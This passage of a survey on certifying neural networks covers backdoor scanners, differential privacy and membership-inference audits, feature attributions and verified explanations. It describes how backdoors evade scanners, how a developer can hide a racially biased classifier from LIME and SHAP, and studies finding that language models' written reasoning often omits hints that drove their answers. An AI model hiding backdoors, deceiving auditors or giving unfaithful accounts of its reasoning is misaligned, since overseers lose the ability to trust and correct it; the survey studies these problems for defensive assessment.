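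A hit rate of 88 per cent with few false alarms would be impossible for undetectable backdoors, so these results confirm that ordinary backdoors are easier to find. The false-alarm rates are uncertain, however, because so few clean models were tested. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could be as high as 21 per cent after no false alarms on 13 clean models, and as high as 39 per cent after none on six.

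A scanner's false-alarm rate matters because most models that a buyer scans are presumably clean. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. A buyer who scanned 1,000 models would get about 50 false alarms and find at most one backdoor.

The result for changes in weights also depended on correcting for the overall size of those changes. Without the correction, the method flagged two of the six clean models because their developers had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The correction removed both false alarms. The threshold for the Qwen model rests on a single clean example. Attempts to camouflage the backdoor did not lower the scores, but the camouflage did not change layers 6 to 8, where the signal was strongest and where an attacker who knew about the method would start.

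Triggers that depend on meaning are harder for Microsoft's approach. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model in which the trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor. Scanners also had less success with a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the output varies. Microsoft's scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six such models.

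An authority can use a scanner to reject some bad models, but a clean scan is not a certificate that a model has no backdoor. Researchers planted all the backdoors in these tests, and a real attacker can choose a kind that the scanner misses.

### Control over training

The most direct protection against a dishonest trainer is to give the trainer no chance to tamper with the network. A bank that trains its own network does not have to trust an outside company, though it must still trust its staff and its data. If the bank cannot afford the computing power, it can ask the company for a cryptographic proof that the company ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. Checking such a proof takes much less work than repeating the training.

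This proof is not enough, because a company can plant the cosine backdoor while following the algorithm exactly. The bank must also control the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this: the bank supplies the numbers, the company proves that it drew them properly, or several servers generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest. Once the algorithm, data and random numbers are fixed, the company has no freedom left to hide a backdoor. Poisoned data is still a danger, because the proof shows only that the company used the agreed data.

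The company needs considerably more computation to produce the proof than to train the model, which would be a heavy burden for a large language model. The arrangement also assumes that the bank knows which algorithm it wants. Many customers pay a company for its expertise as well as its computers, and let it choose the design, the data and the training method. A proof would then show only that the company ran its own program correctly, and that program could still plant a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case to future work.

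## Membership inference: a language model trained with differential privacy

A model can reveal whose records it was trained on, even if its developer controlled every step of training. Suppose a hospital trains a network on the records of patients at its HIV clinic. Anyone who can show that a particular man's record was in the training data has learned his diagnosis, even if the network never outputs any of the record.

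### How the attack works

Training reduces a network's error on its training records, so the network usually fits them better than similar records it has never seen. The simplest membership inference attack calculates the network's loss, a measure of its error, on a record and guesses that the record is a member of the training set if the loss is low.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested this attack on a classifier they trained on half of the CIFAR-10 images. The attack was right 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. But of the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be training images, only 48 per cent were training images.

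Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is. An attack that identifies one person in 1,000 with certainty and guesses about everyone else is right 50.05 per cent of the time. A useless attack that does very slightly better than a coin toss on everyone can have the same accuracy. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of training records that the attack identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of other records that it wrongly flags). At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the simple attack identified no training images.

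Their attack, LiRA, accounts for some records being easy to fit even when a network hasn't trained on them. The attacker trains many comparison models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group's losses on the record are closer to the target model's. If the losses are around 0.2 with the record and 1.0 without it, a loss of 0.3 suggests membership. For an easier record, both groups might have losses below 0.1, so a loss of 0.3 would not suggest membership. At low false-positive rates, LiRA identified ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

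### The limit set by differential privacy

Differential privacy limits all such attacks, including ones that nobody has invented yet. It is a property of a training procedure that involves randomness. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record. A procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible trained models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ

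Suppose D contains the man's record and D′ does not, and let E be all the models that would lead an attacker to answer "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is its false-positive rate (FPR), so

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

This certificate assumes nothing about the attacker's method, knowledge or computing power, and it holds for every record, however unusual. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.39, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent and with a negligible δ, an attacker can identify a member at most 0.74 per cent of the time.

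The limit is looser for an attacker who tolerates more false alarms. With ε = 2, the definition permits an attack that identifies 88 per cent of members and wrongly flags 12 per cent of other records. With ε = 8, which developers often accept to preserve accuracy, it permits an attack that identifies 99.97 per cent of members and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of other records. An authority should therefore ask for the value of ε, because the term "differentially private" alone guarantees very little.

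### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train a network with this property is called DP-SGD. Each training step goes like this:

1. The algorithm picks a batch of records at random.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each record. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit, the algorithm shrinks it to that limit, much as Abstract Gradient Training does against poisoning.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to the total for every weight, divides by the batch size and updates the weights.

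Clipping limits how much one record can change the weights, and the noise hides most of that change. Choosing batches at random adds protection, because an attacker does not know which steps used the record. The developer calculates ε for the whole training run from the amount of noise, the chance of selecting a record and the number of steps.

### VaultGemma

Google used DP-SGD to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters released in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google trained the model on the same 13 trillion tokens it had used for the largest Gemma 2 model.

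The settings show why private training takes so much compute. If the clipping limit is one unit, the noise for each weight has a standard deviation of 0.61 units, and across a billion weights the noise has a total length of about 19,000 units. A batch of 1,000 sequences could produce a combined gradient of at most 1,000 units, much smaller than the noise. Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences and took 100,000 steps.

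To test for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no copies, even when they allowed differences of up to 10 per cent, whereas every non-private Gemma model had produced some. Such tests can miss text that a more persistent attacker would recover. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) found in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?* that the standard test considerably understates the risk, because it accepts only an exact copy in the model's single most likely continuation. The test on VaultGemma did count near copies, but for text that occurs in only one sequence, the privacy proof is stronger evidence than any such test.

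Training with differential privacy made VaultGemma much less capable. The table compares it with a non-private model of the same size and with GPT-2, released in 2019. The first four rows come from Google's report. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), which had each model write encyclopedia articles and measured the percentage of claims that the real articles supported.

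| Test (per cent) | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Supported claims in articles about AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
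| Supported claims in articles about science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Gemma 3 is a newer design, so privacy may not account for the whole difference. Ramesh and colleagues also tested a Gemma 2 model trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma. It scored 49.4 and 50.3 per cent on the two kinds of article, but it has twice as many parameters. GPT-2 did as well on the science articles, even though they were all written after its release.

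When Google released VaultGemma, it was the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), part of Google's follow-up work, describes private fine-tuning of larger models, with several billion parameters. A privacy guarantee for fine-tuning, like a certificate against poisoning, does not cover the original training.

### Facts that appear in many sequences

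VaultGemma's certificate protects individual training sequences rather than a person or a fact. According to Google's announcement, also called *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in one sequence, but it can generally provide a fact that occurs in many. A man's home address, for example, might appear on dozens of web pages. Google's sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit.

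Protection weakens quickly when a fact appears in more than one sequence. The simplest calculation multiplies ε by the number of sequences that contain the fact. With three sequences, ε is 6, and the limit on the true-positive rate at 0.1 per cent false positives rises from 0.74 to 40 per cent. With four, the formula gives more than 100 per cent, so it no longer limits the rate. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting all of a user's data as one unit would be better where developers can tell which data belong to which user. Developers usually cannot tell this for text collected from the web.

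Actual leakage may be much lower than this calculation allows. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four models on data containing 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times, then prompted the models with the text before each one. After ordinary fine-tuning, two of the models revealed at least half of the details that appeared ten times. Clipping without noise delayed the leak but did not reliably prevent it. After private fine-tuning with ε = 5, none of the models revealed anything, even at 50 repetitions. The simple calculation gives ε = 250 for 50 copies, so the proof does not explain this result, and a different attack might succeed.

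The same mechanism also stops a model from learning useful rare facts. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. A hospital might want a model to learn about a rare drug reaction without learning about the patient who had it, but differential privacy does not distinguish between the two.

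### Proofs and audits

A proof of differential privacy gives an upper limit on leakage, and an attack gives a lower one. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) explains how auditors turn the inequality round to get

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If an attack identifies 5 per cent of members with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, ε must be at least ln 5, or about 1.6. A developer who claimed ε = 1 would have made a mistake in the proof or the software.

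Auditors usually plant records, called canaries, in the training data. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had a language model write unusual but readable emails, inserted 3,000 of them and kept another 3,000 for comparison. The number of canaries limits how high an ε an audit can prove. Even if an attack makes no mistakes, 3,000 comparison records establish only that its false-positive rate is below about 0.1 per cent, so the audit cannot prove that ε is higher than about 6.9.

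The gap between the two limits depends on the attack. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that audits of DP-SGD have come within 30 per cent of the proved ε under a broad range of assumptions about the attacker, including some audits in which the attacker saw only the final model. But *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports audited values below 0.5 for image classifiers with a proved ε of 8, when the canaries were random images. The same kind of training can therefore look almost perfectly private or nearly as leaky as the proof allows, and a developer who chooses the audit can choose one that makes the model look more private.

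Modi and colleagues also show how to lower an audit result by removing suspicious records during training, using scores from the privately trained model itself to identify them. The proved ε stays the same, but the audited value falls to nearly zero in many of their tests. They suggest that either the true leakage is much lower than the proof allows or existing audits miss it. An authority can treat a high audit result as a refutation of the developer's claim, but until someone settles which explanation is right, it should not accept a low result as a certificate.

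Audits of large language models are also expensive, because the usual methods need planted records and sometimes repeated training. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes a way to audit a finished model without either, by correcting for differences between the training records and the comparison records. Such differences have misled researchers before. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues criticise earlier attacks whose testers compared the training data with newer text, because an attack can then succeed by recognising the date of a text rather than whether it was in the training data.

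Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models, with up to 1 billion parameters and no privacy protection, to test LiRA properly. The probability that LiRA ranked a random member above a random non-member stayed below 70 per cent when a model saw each text once and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, both common choices. For the largest model it was 55 per cent, barely better than chance. It reached 75 per cent for a smaller model that also saw each text once but trained on much less text than usual. Repeating the training data made the attack stronger. For one 140-million-parameter model, the probability rose from 57 per cent after one pass through the data to 80 per cent after ten.

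These results suggest that most web text in an ordinary language model faces little danger from membership inference, but they do not show that exceptional records are safe. LiRA's 1,000 most confident guesses about another model included 713 real members. Extracting even the most exposed of these with a 90 per cent chance of success would have taken more than 230,000 attempts. An attacker can therefore infer that a record was in the training data even when an extraction test fails to recover it.

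A buyer also needs evidence that the developer added the noise, and the finished weights cannot provide it. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google now uses to train models for its Android keyboard. Phones encrypt their data so that only programs on a published list can process it, inside secure hardware that hides it from Google's operators. Outsiders can read the programs and check the clipping and noise. The guarantee then depends on the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that it has known weaknesses.

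### Conflicts with other properties

Song and colleagues showed in 2019 that adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked versions of its training images to become more robust, can also make membership inference easier. A likely reason is that the network fits each training image and its surroundings more closely, which widens the gap between its behavior on those images and on images it has not seen.

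The conflict can be avoided. A privately trained network keeps its privacy guarantee if a developer modifies it without using the training data again. Randomised smoothing, which certifies a classifier by adding noise to its inputs, meets this condition. A developer could therefore smooth a private network and hold certificates for both properties, although each kind of noise tends to reduce accuracy. Private training also helps a little against poisoning, because it limits each record's influence on the model. But this guarantee weakens with each additional poisoned record and is too weak to be useful against 250 poisoned documents.

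The conflict between privacy and accuracy is better documented. Modi and colleagues cite a best accuracy of about 60 per cent on CIFAR-10 with ε near 1, compared with more than 99 per cent without privacy. Accuracy above 80 per cent required an ε of about 8. These figures date from 2021 and 2022, and better engineering can reduce the loss of accuracy. Daly and colleagues report that Google's new system produces more accurate keyboard models than the old one, with a smaller ε, partly because it can control when each phone's data enter the training.

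Private fine-tuning seems to harm a model less than private training from the start. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on new encyclopedia articles. On articles about science, 56.1 per cent of the model's claims were correct without privacy and 53.5 per cent with ε = 8. On articles about AI, the figures were 37.7 and 31.6 per cent. The original model had scored 32.9 per cent on these articles, so private fine-tuning produced no measurable gain there. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage the model's existing knowledge, but it spread the model's probabilities over more possible next words, which may make false statements more likely.

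The loss of accuracy can also fall unevenly on different groups, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported in 2019. Suppose a batch contains 950 records from one group of patients and 50 from another, and each record contributes at most one unit to what the network learns about its own group. Noise of 20 units is about 2 per cent of the larger group's maximum contribution but 40 per cent of the smaller group's. Clipping can add to the problem, because unusual records often have the longest gradients, which clipping shortens the most. Modi and colleagues found that their additional filtering had only a mild uneven effect when minority groups were large enough or the filter removed few records, but this result applies to the filter, not to the private training underneath it. An authority that sets a maximum ε for a medical network should therefore also set a minimum accuracy for each group of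 patients, and test the private version of the network against those minimums.

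## Explanations tested and explanations proved

In Huang and colleagues' equation, trustworthiness is certification plus explanation. The most common kind of explanation for a single output is a feature attribution, a list of numbers that estimates how much each part of the input contributed. The heat maps used to look for shortcuts in chest X-ray models are attributions drawn as pictures. Because an attribution is an estimate, someone has to test whether it is faithful. For some networks, a verifier can prove that a different kind of explanation is correct.

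### Attributing a loan decision

LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods, need only a network's inputs and outputs. Both alter the input many times, record the network's answers and fit a simple linear model g to the results. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the shared objective as choosing the g that minimises

Σ (f(x′) − g(x′))² π(x′) + Ω(g)

Here f is the network, x′ is an altered input, π(x′) is a weight that depends on how close x′ is to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for the complexity of g. The coefficients of g are the attribution. LIME sets π and Ω by rules of thumb, while SHAP derives them from game theory.

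Suppose a lender's network has three inputs, each between 0 and 1, and calculates

score = 2 × income + 2 × ReLU(savings + record − 1)

where "record" stands for the applicant's repayment record. The lender approves any score of at least 2. One applicant has 1 for all three features and scores 4. SHAP compares this applicant with a baseline, say 0 for everything, by switching the features from 0 to 1 one at a time and averaging what each adds over all six possible orders:

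- Income adds 2 in every order, so its attribution is 2.
- Savings adds 2 if the record has already switched and nothing otherwise, so its attribution is 1.
- The record's attribution is also 1, for the same reason.

The attributions add up to 4, the full difference between the two scores. If we restrict LIME to small changes around the applicant and ignore its complexity penalty, it gives all three features a coefficient of 2, because the ReLU neuron is active there and a small drop in any feature lowers the score by twice that amount. SHAP divides the score's difference from a baseline among the features, whereas LIME measures slopes near the applicant. Both results are correct, but a loan officer who saw only one list might not know which of these it showed.

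### Maps that survive random weights

Some attributions hardly depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. An explanation of what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, the method used in the study of collapsed lungs, did change. Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU neuron, produced almost the same map throughout, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided BackProp with Grad-CAM.

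In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. Guided BackProp still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer.

These maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without any training. People see the outline of a bird and assume the network used it to recognise the bird. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input can mislead people in a similar way. In an image of a digit on a black background, the background pixels have the value zero, so their attribution is zero whatever the weights are, and the shape of the digit remains visible.

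*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result depends on the task. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. There, both plain gradients and Guided BackProp highlighted the right object, and their maps differed from those of a random network. The test therefore gave no reason to prefer one method to the other. Passing it is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because nobody knows what the correct map looks like. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to show which patches of an image it uses. Its maps changed greatly when its weights were randomised, so they depend on the weights, but the test cannot establish that they are complete.

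### A biased classifier with innocent explanations

Slack and colleagues considered a developer who wants to deceive a regulator. LIME and SHAP query the classifier on altered inputs, and many of these look unlike real data. LIME's random noise might, for example, give a defendant 2.7 previous convictions. A developer can exploit this in three steps:

1. Build the biased classifier that will make the real decisions.
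2. Train a second classifier to distinguish real records from altered ones.
3. Use the biased classifier for records that look real, and a harmless rule for the rest.

The researchers tried this on the records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, taken from a dataset about COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. Their biased classifier labelled defendants high-risk if they were African American and low-risk otherwise. The harmless rule used one or two invented features unrelated to race. Slack and colleagues report that neither LIME nor SHAP flagged race as important for any test case. They got similar results with data on crime in American communities and on German loan applicants.

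The explanations described the classifier's behaviour on artificial records, but the regulator wanted to know about its behaviour on real ones. On real records, it labelled every African American defendant high-risk and nobody else, so a simpler check, a table of decisions by race, would have exposed the bias. The developer could hide the bias only from a method that relies on unrealistic inputs.

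### Language models' written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and users may take it as a record of how the model reached its answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested this assumption in 2023 by showing models example questions whose correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell. In their written reasoning, they almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for choosing (A). Prompts that hinted at a wrong answer had a larger effect and lowered one model's accuracy by about 36 percentage points.

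In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, by adding hints to the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied that such reasoning can still be highly informative. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but models nearly always wrote out the steps when a hint took several steps to use. If METR is right, a reviewer can learn more from the written reasoning on hard problems than on easy ones.

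Later research has compared models' written reasoning with their internal activity. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) covers methods for decoding and changing answers that are already determined before a model writes its reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) calls reasoning "epiphenomenal" when it accompanies an answer without helping to produce it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers how a model's working and its reply can differ in faithfulness when the two are shown separately. A reviewer who reads only the reply may therefore miss something that the working reveals.

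### Explanations that a verifier can prove

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input features that guarantees the output. If these features keep their values, the output stays the same however the others vary within a stated range, and leaving out any one feature would break the guarantee. Kwiatkowska and Zhang contrast such explanations with attributions, which rely on heuristics and come without a guarantee.

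The lender's network is small enough to work out an explanation by hand. Let every feature vary between 0 and 1. Start by holding all three at the applicant's value of 1, then try to release them one by one:

1. Release income. Savings and record are still 1, so the score is 2 × income + 2, which is never below 2. The approval is safe, and income can stay released.
2. Release savings as well. If income and savings both fall to 0, the score is 0 and the lender refuses. Savings must stay fixed.
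3. Release the record as well as income. If both fall to 0, the score is again 0, so the record must also stay fixed.

The explanation is that savings and record together guarantee approval, whatever the applicant's income. Each step is a verification query, like those about ACAS Xu. The proof in step 1 shows that the set is sufficient, and the counterexamples in steps 2 and 3 show that it is minimal. An explanation can therefore come with a certificate, which should state the network, the input, the fixed features and the range.

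The result depends on the order of the steps. If the engineer releases the record first, then savings, both can stay released because an income of 1 is enough for approval, which leaves income alone as the explanation. Both this explanation and the first are minimal, meaning that neither contains an unnecessary feature, but only this one is the smallest possible. An applicant who received the first explanation could easily conclude, wrongly, that income did not matter.

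An abductive explanation also contains information that an attribution lacks. If the lender raised the threshold from 2 to 3, the SHAP attributions of the score would still be 2, 1 and 1, but all three features would have to stay fixed. The explanation depends too on how much the features may change. With the original threshold and changes of at most 0.3, the lowest possible score is 2.2, so approval is guaranteed without fixing any feature. The explanation is then empty, which means the decision is locally robust.

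### Running times and sizes

An image with 784 pixels can require 784 queries, each of which is NP-hard in general. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, an algorithm that tests features in groups where possible and reuses work from earlier queries. For a traffic-sign network with 20 ReLU neurons, FaVeX took 26 seconds on average, compared with 518 seconds when testing features one at a time. The table gives its results for handwritten digits.

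| ReLU neurons | Largest change per pixel | Pixels in the explanation (of 784) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| About 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| About 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The last row is an average over only three images. The permitted change also grows down the table, so network size does not account for the whole increase.

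The verifier often ran out of time on the two larger networks, so De Palma and Urban changed the definition of an explanation. Their definition separates the pixels for which the verifier found a change of answer from those it could not decide. For the largest network, the first group averages 207 pixels and the second 249. Fixing both groups still guarantees the network's answer, but some of the undecided pixels may be unnecessary. Under the older definition, the explanations were about the same size, took four hours per image and included no pixel for which the verifier had found a change of answer.

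Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, consider one dangerous mistake at a time, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. Their tool, ViTaX, ranks features by their influence on the dangerous label's score. It then looks for the longest list, starting from the top of the ranking, whose features can all change by a set amount without that label overtaking the correct one. On average, ViTaX took 12 seconds and gave 121 pixels for handwritten digits, and took 47 seconds and gave 31 features for traffic signs. An earlier tool, VeriX, took 700 and 1,536 seconds and gave 472 and 765 features.

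ViTaX lists features that may change, so a short list means that its guarantee covers few changes. Wang and colleagues count its shorter lists as an advantage over VeriX, but a short list is a strong result for VeriX because it lists features that must stay fixed. Fixing the features on ViTaX's list does not guarantee the network's answer. When the researchers did this for traffic signs and replaced the other features with parts of images with the dangerous label, the network switched to that label in 30 per cent of trials. ViTaX's guarantee also does not rule out the network mistaking the stop sign for a third sign.

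ViTaX also produced explanations for residual networks with up to 694,000 parameters in about a minute each. For these it used the CP-Star solver, which comes from work on probabilistic robustness analysis, so the results probably have a statistical guarantee rather than a proof.

### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models people can understand from the start, and that explaining black boxes afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice. An explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one would be equivalent to the model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same view and doubts that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box. It objects that most people never try to build an interpretable alternative.

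A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs, so a person can plot each feature's effect as a curve. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows that this design also makes explanations much easier to prove. Suppose a score is 4.5 above the threshold, and changes to four features could lower it by at most 5, 2, 1.5 and 0.5. Fixing the first feature leaves a possible drop of 4, so the decision cannot change. Fixing any other single feature leaves a possible drop of at least 7, which is enough to change it. A verifier can measure each feature's largest drop separately, and fixing the features with the largest drops first gives the smallest possible explanation.

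In the experiments, each feature's network had hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 neurons. The table compares the new method with the usual one, which releases features one by one, starting with those that affect the output least.

| Data | Features | Model's accuracy | Explanation size, new method | Explanation size, usual method | Time, new method | Time, usual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
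| Breast tumours | 30 | 97.4% | 4.0 | 16.3 | 36 s | 637 s |
| Loan repayment | 20 | 94.9% | 3.8 | 3.8 | 133 s | 408 s |
| Home-equity credit (FICO HELOC) | 23 | 69.0% | 5.6 | 9.5 | 318 s | 250 s |

The tumour explanations are much weaker guarantees than the others because they cover changes of only 0.01 on a normalised scale, rather than 0.5. The home-equity model is wrong about three applicants in ten, and proving an explanation of a decision does not show that the decision is correct.

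Bassan and colleagues also tested whether people could skip the proofs and rely on the curves. They replaced each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, which took only 5 to 7 seconds per explanation. A verifier could confirm just 31 per cent of the resulting explanations for loan repayment and 25 per cent for home-equity credit, so looking only at sampled points can mislead people even when the model is designed to be easy to read.

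The main reply to Rudin is that interpretable models perform worse on some tasks. For example, an additive model cannot learn to output yes only when exactly one of two switches is on. Its scores for "both off" and "both on" have the same sum as its scores for "only the first on" and "only the second on", because each pair contains every switch setting once. But to classify all four cases correctly, the model would need the first two scores to be below the threshold and the other two to be at or above it, which would make the sums unequal. Images contain many such interactions, since a dark pixel means little without its neighbours. Rudin gives an example of an interpretable model for computer vision, so the limitation applies to additive models and not to all interpretable models.

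Rudin's position is most convincing for tables of meaningful features, such as a defendant's age and previous convictions, where a developer can build both an interpretable model and a black-box model and compare them. If the interpretable model is just as accurate, there is little reason to use the other. For a task such as reading mammograms, an authority that insisted on an interpretable model might have to accept more missed cancers, so it should ask the developer to measure the difference in accuracy before it decides whether to require one.

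### Explanations that people can use

A doctor or loan officer can read a list of four features, but a list of 457 pixels covers more than half of the image, and De Palma and Urban themselves call such an explanation too coarse to be meaningful. This is partly because the proof must hold for every combination of pixel values in the range, including images that no camera would produce. The pixels for which the verifier found a change in the network's answer can be more helpful. In one of De Palma and Urban's examples, these pixels trace how one digit could turn into another.

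Short explanations can also be hard to use. A borrower cannot interpret a range of 0.5 on a normalised scale until someone converts it into pounds or years. A refused borrower also needs to know what would change the decision, but an abductive explanation lists what keeps it the same. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that experts still need to test whether explanations like theirs are useful in practice.

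Choosing the set of features before running the verifier avoids the long lists. A developer who suspects that an X-ray network relies on markings at the edge of the image can fix every pixel inside the patient's body, let the edge pixels vary within a set range, and check whether the diagnosis can change. This takes one query instead of hundreds, and a radiologist can understand the answer. If the verifier proves that the diagnosis stays the same, no change to the markings within that range could have altered it for that patient. If it finds a counterexample, the developer has an image to investigate.

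## Whether a certificate needs an explanation of the network

Huang makes certification depend on correct explanations, while defenders of computational reliabilism think evidence of reliability can be enough. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, side with Huang and offer a proof that two models can give identical predictions in every test but rely on different inputs, so that one fails when conditions change. They conclude that certifying a model against such failures requires certifying its explanations as well as its predictions.

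### Two models with identical test results

The theorem is about what Shakhovska and colleagues call prediction-side certificates. These cover anything an assessor can calculate from the test inputs, their correct labels and the model's outputs, such as accuracy, calibration error and conformal coverage. The theorem states that, for any margin below 50 percentage points, a reliable model and a compromised one can agree on all of these measures even though the compromised model will be less accurate in use by that margin.

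The proof uses a dormant input, which is always zero in the test data but becomes active in use. Suppose a model decides whether a bridge can reopen after an earthquake. It receives a measure of stiffness s, a measure of damage d and a fault signal v from a sensor, and it reopens the bridge if the score is above zero. The two models calculate these scores:

- Reliable model: 3s − 4d
- Compromised model: 3s − 4d + 12v

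The sensor worked throughout testing, so v was always zero. The proof then goes like this:

1. When v is zero, the two models give every bridge the same score. Any statistic based on those scores is therefore the same for both.
2. The models differ in how sensitive they are to their inputs. The sizes of the weights are 3, 4 and 0 in the reliable model, and 3, 4 and 12 in the compromised one. Shakhovska and colleagues compare such lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which they call fidelity. Here it is 5/13, or 0.38, where 1 would mean identical proportions. A larger weight on v would lower it further.
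3. In use, the sensor breaks and v becomes 1. A badly damaged bridge with s = 1 and d = 2 scores −5 in the reliable model, which keeps it closed. The compromised model gives it a score of 7 and reopens it.

No statistical test of the sampled predictions can do better than chance at telling the models apart, because both produce the same data.

Shakhovska and colleagues checked the result on artificial data by adding a column of zeros and giving it a weight of 8 in the compromised model. This model and the reliable one both had an accuracy of 82.4 per cent, a conformal coverage of 88.2 per cent and a calibration error of 0.020, but fidelity fell to 0.19. Once the dormant input became active, the reliable model's accuracy stayed at 82.4 per cent, while the compromised model's fell to 40.9 per cent. Even when the input varied in testing with a standard deviation of 0.1, the models' coverage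 differed by less than half a percentage point.

### The competence envelope

Shakhovska and colleagues want a certificate to state the conditions under which people can trust both a model's predictions and its explanations. They call these conditions the competence envelope. It has four dimensions: distribution shift, scarce training data, contaminated data and limited computing resources. In their experiments, a model is inside the envelope if its conformal coverage is at least 88 per cent and its sensitivities have drifted by at most 0.20 from those of a reference model. Drift is one minus fidelity, so zero means no change.

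Their main experiment used 30,066 messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on war. A linear model learned from messages sent in January 2026 to predict whether a message would be widely forwarded. The table shows how well it did on messages from January and May.

| Training messages | Test month | Coverage | Drift | Accuracy | Inside the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | January | 95.3% | 0.13 | 86.7% | Yes |
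| 300 | January | 90.6% | 0.33 | 72.4% | No |
| 4,000 | May | 81.0% | 0.13 | 66.3% | No |
| 300 | May | 84.3% | 0.33 | 61.0% | No |

Shakhovska and colleagues infer that each check catches failures that the other misses, because coverage changed as the months passed and drift changed when training data was scarce. Their evidence is weaker than it looks. They calculate drift from the model's weights, which stay fixed after training, so later messages could not have changed it. With 300 training messages, coverage remained acceptable, but an ordinary test would have revealed that accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than with 4,000.

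In another experiment, an attacker added a rare phrase to some of the widely forwarded training messages. The attacker then added the same phrase to other messages to make the model predict that they would spread.

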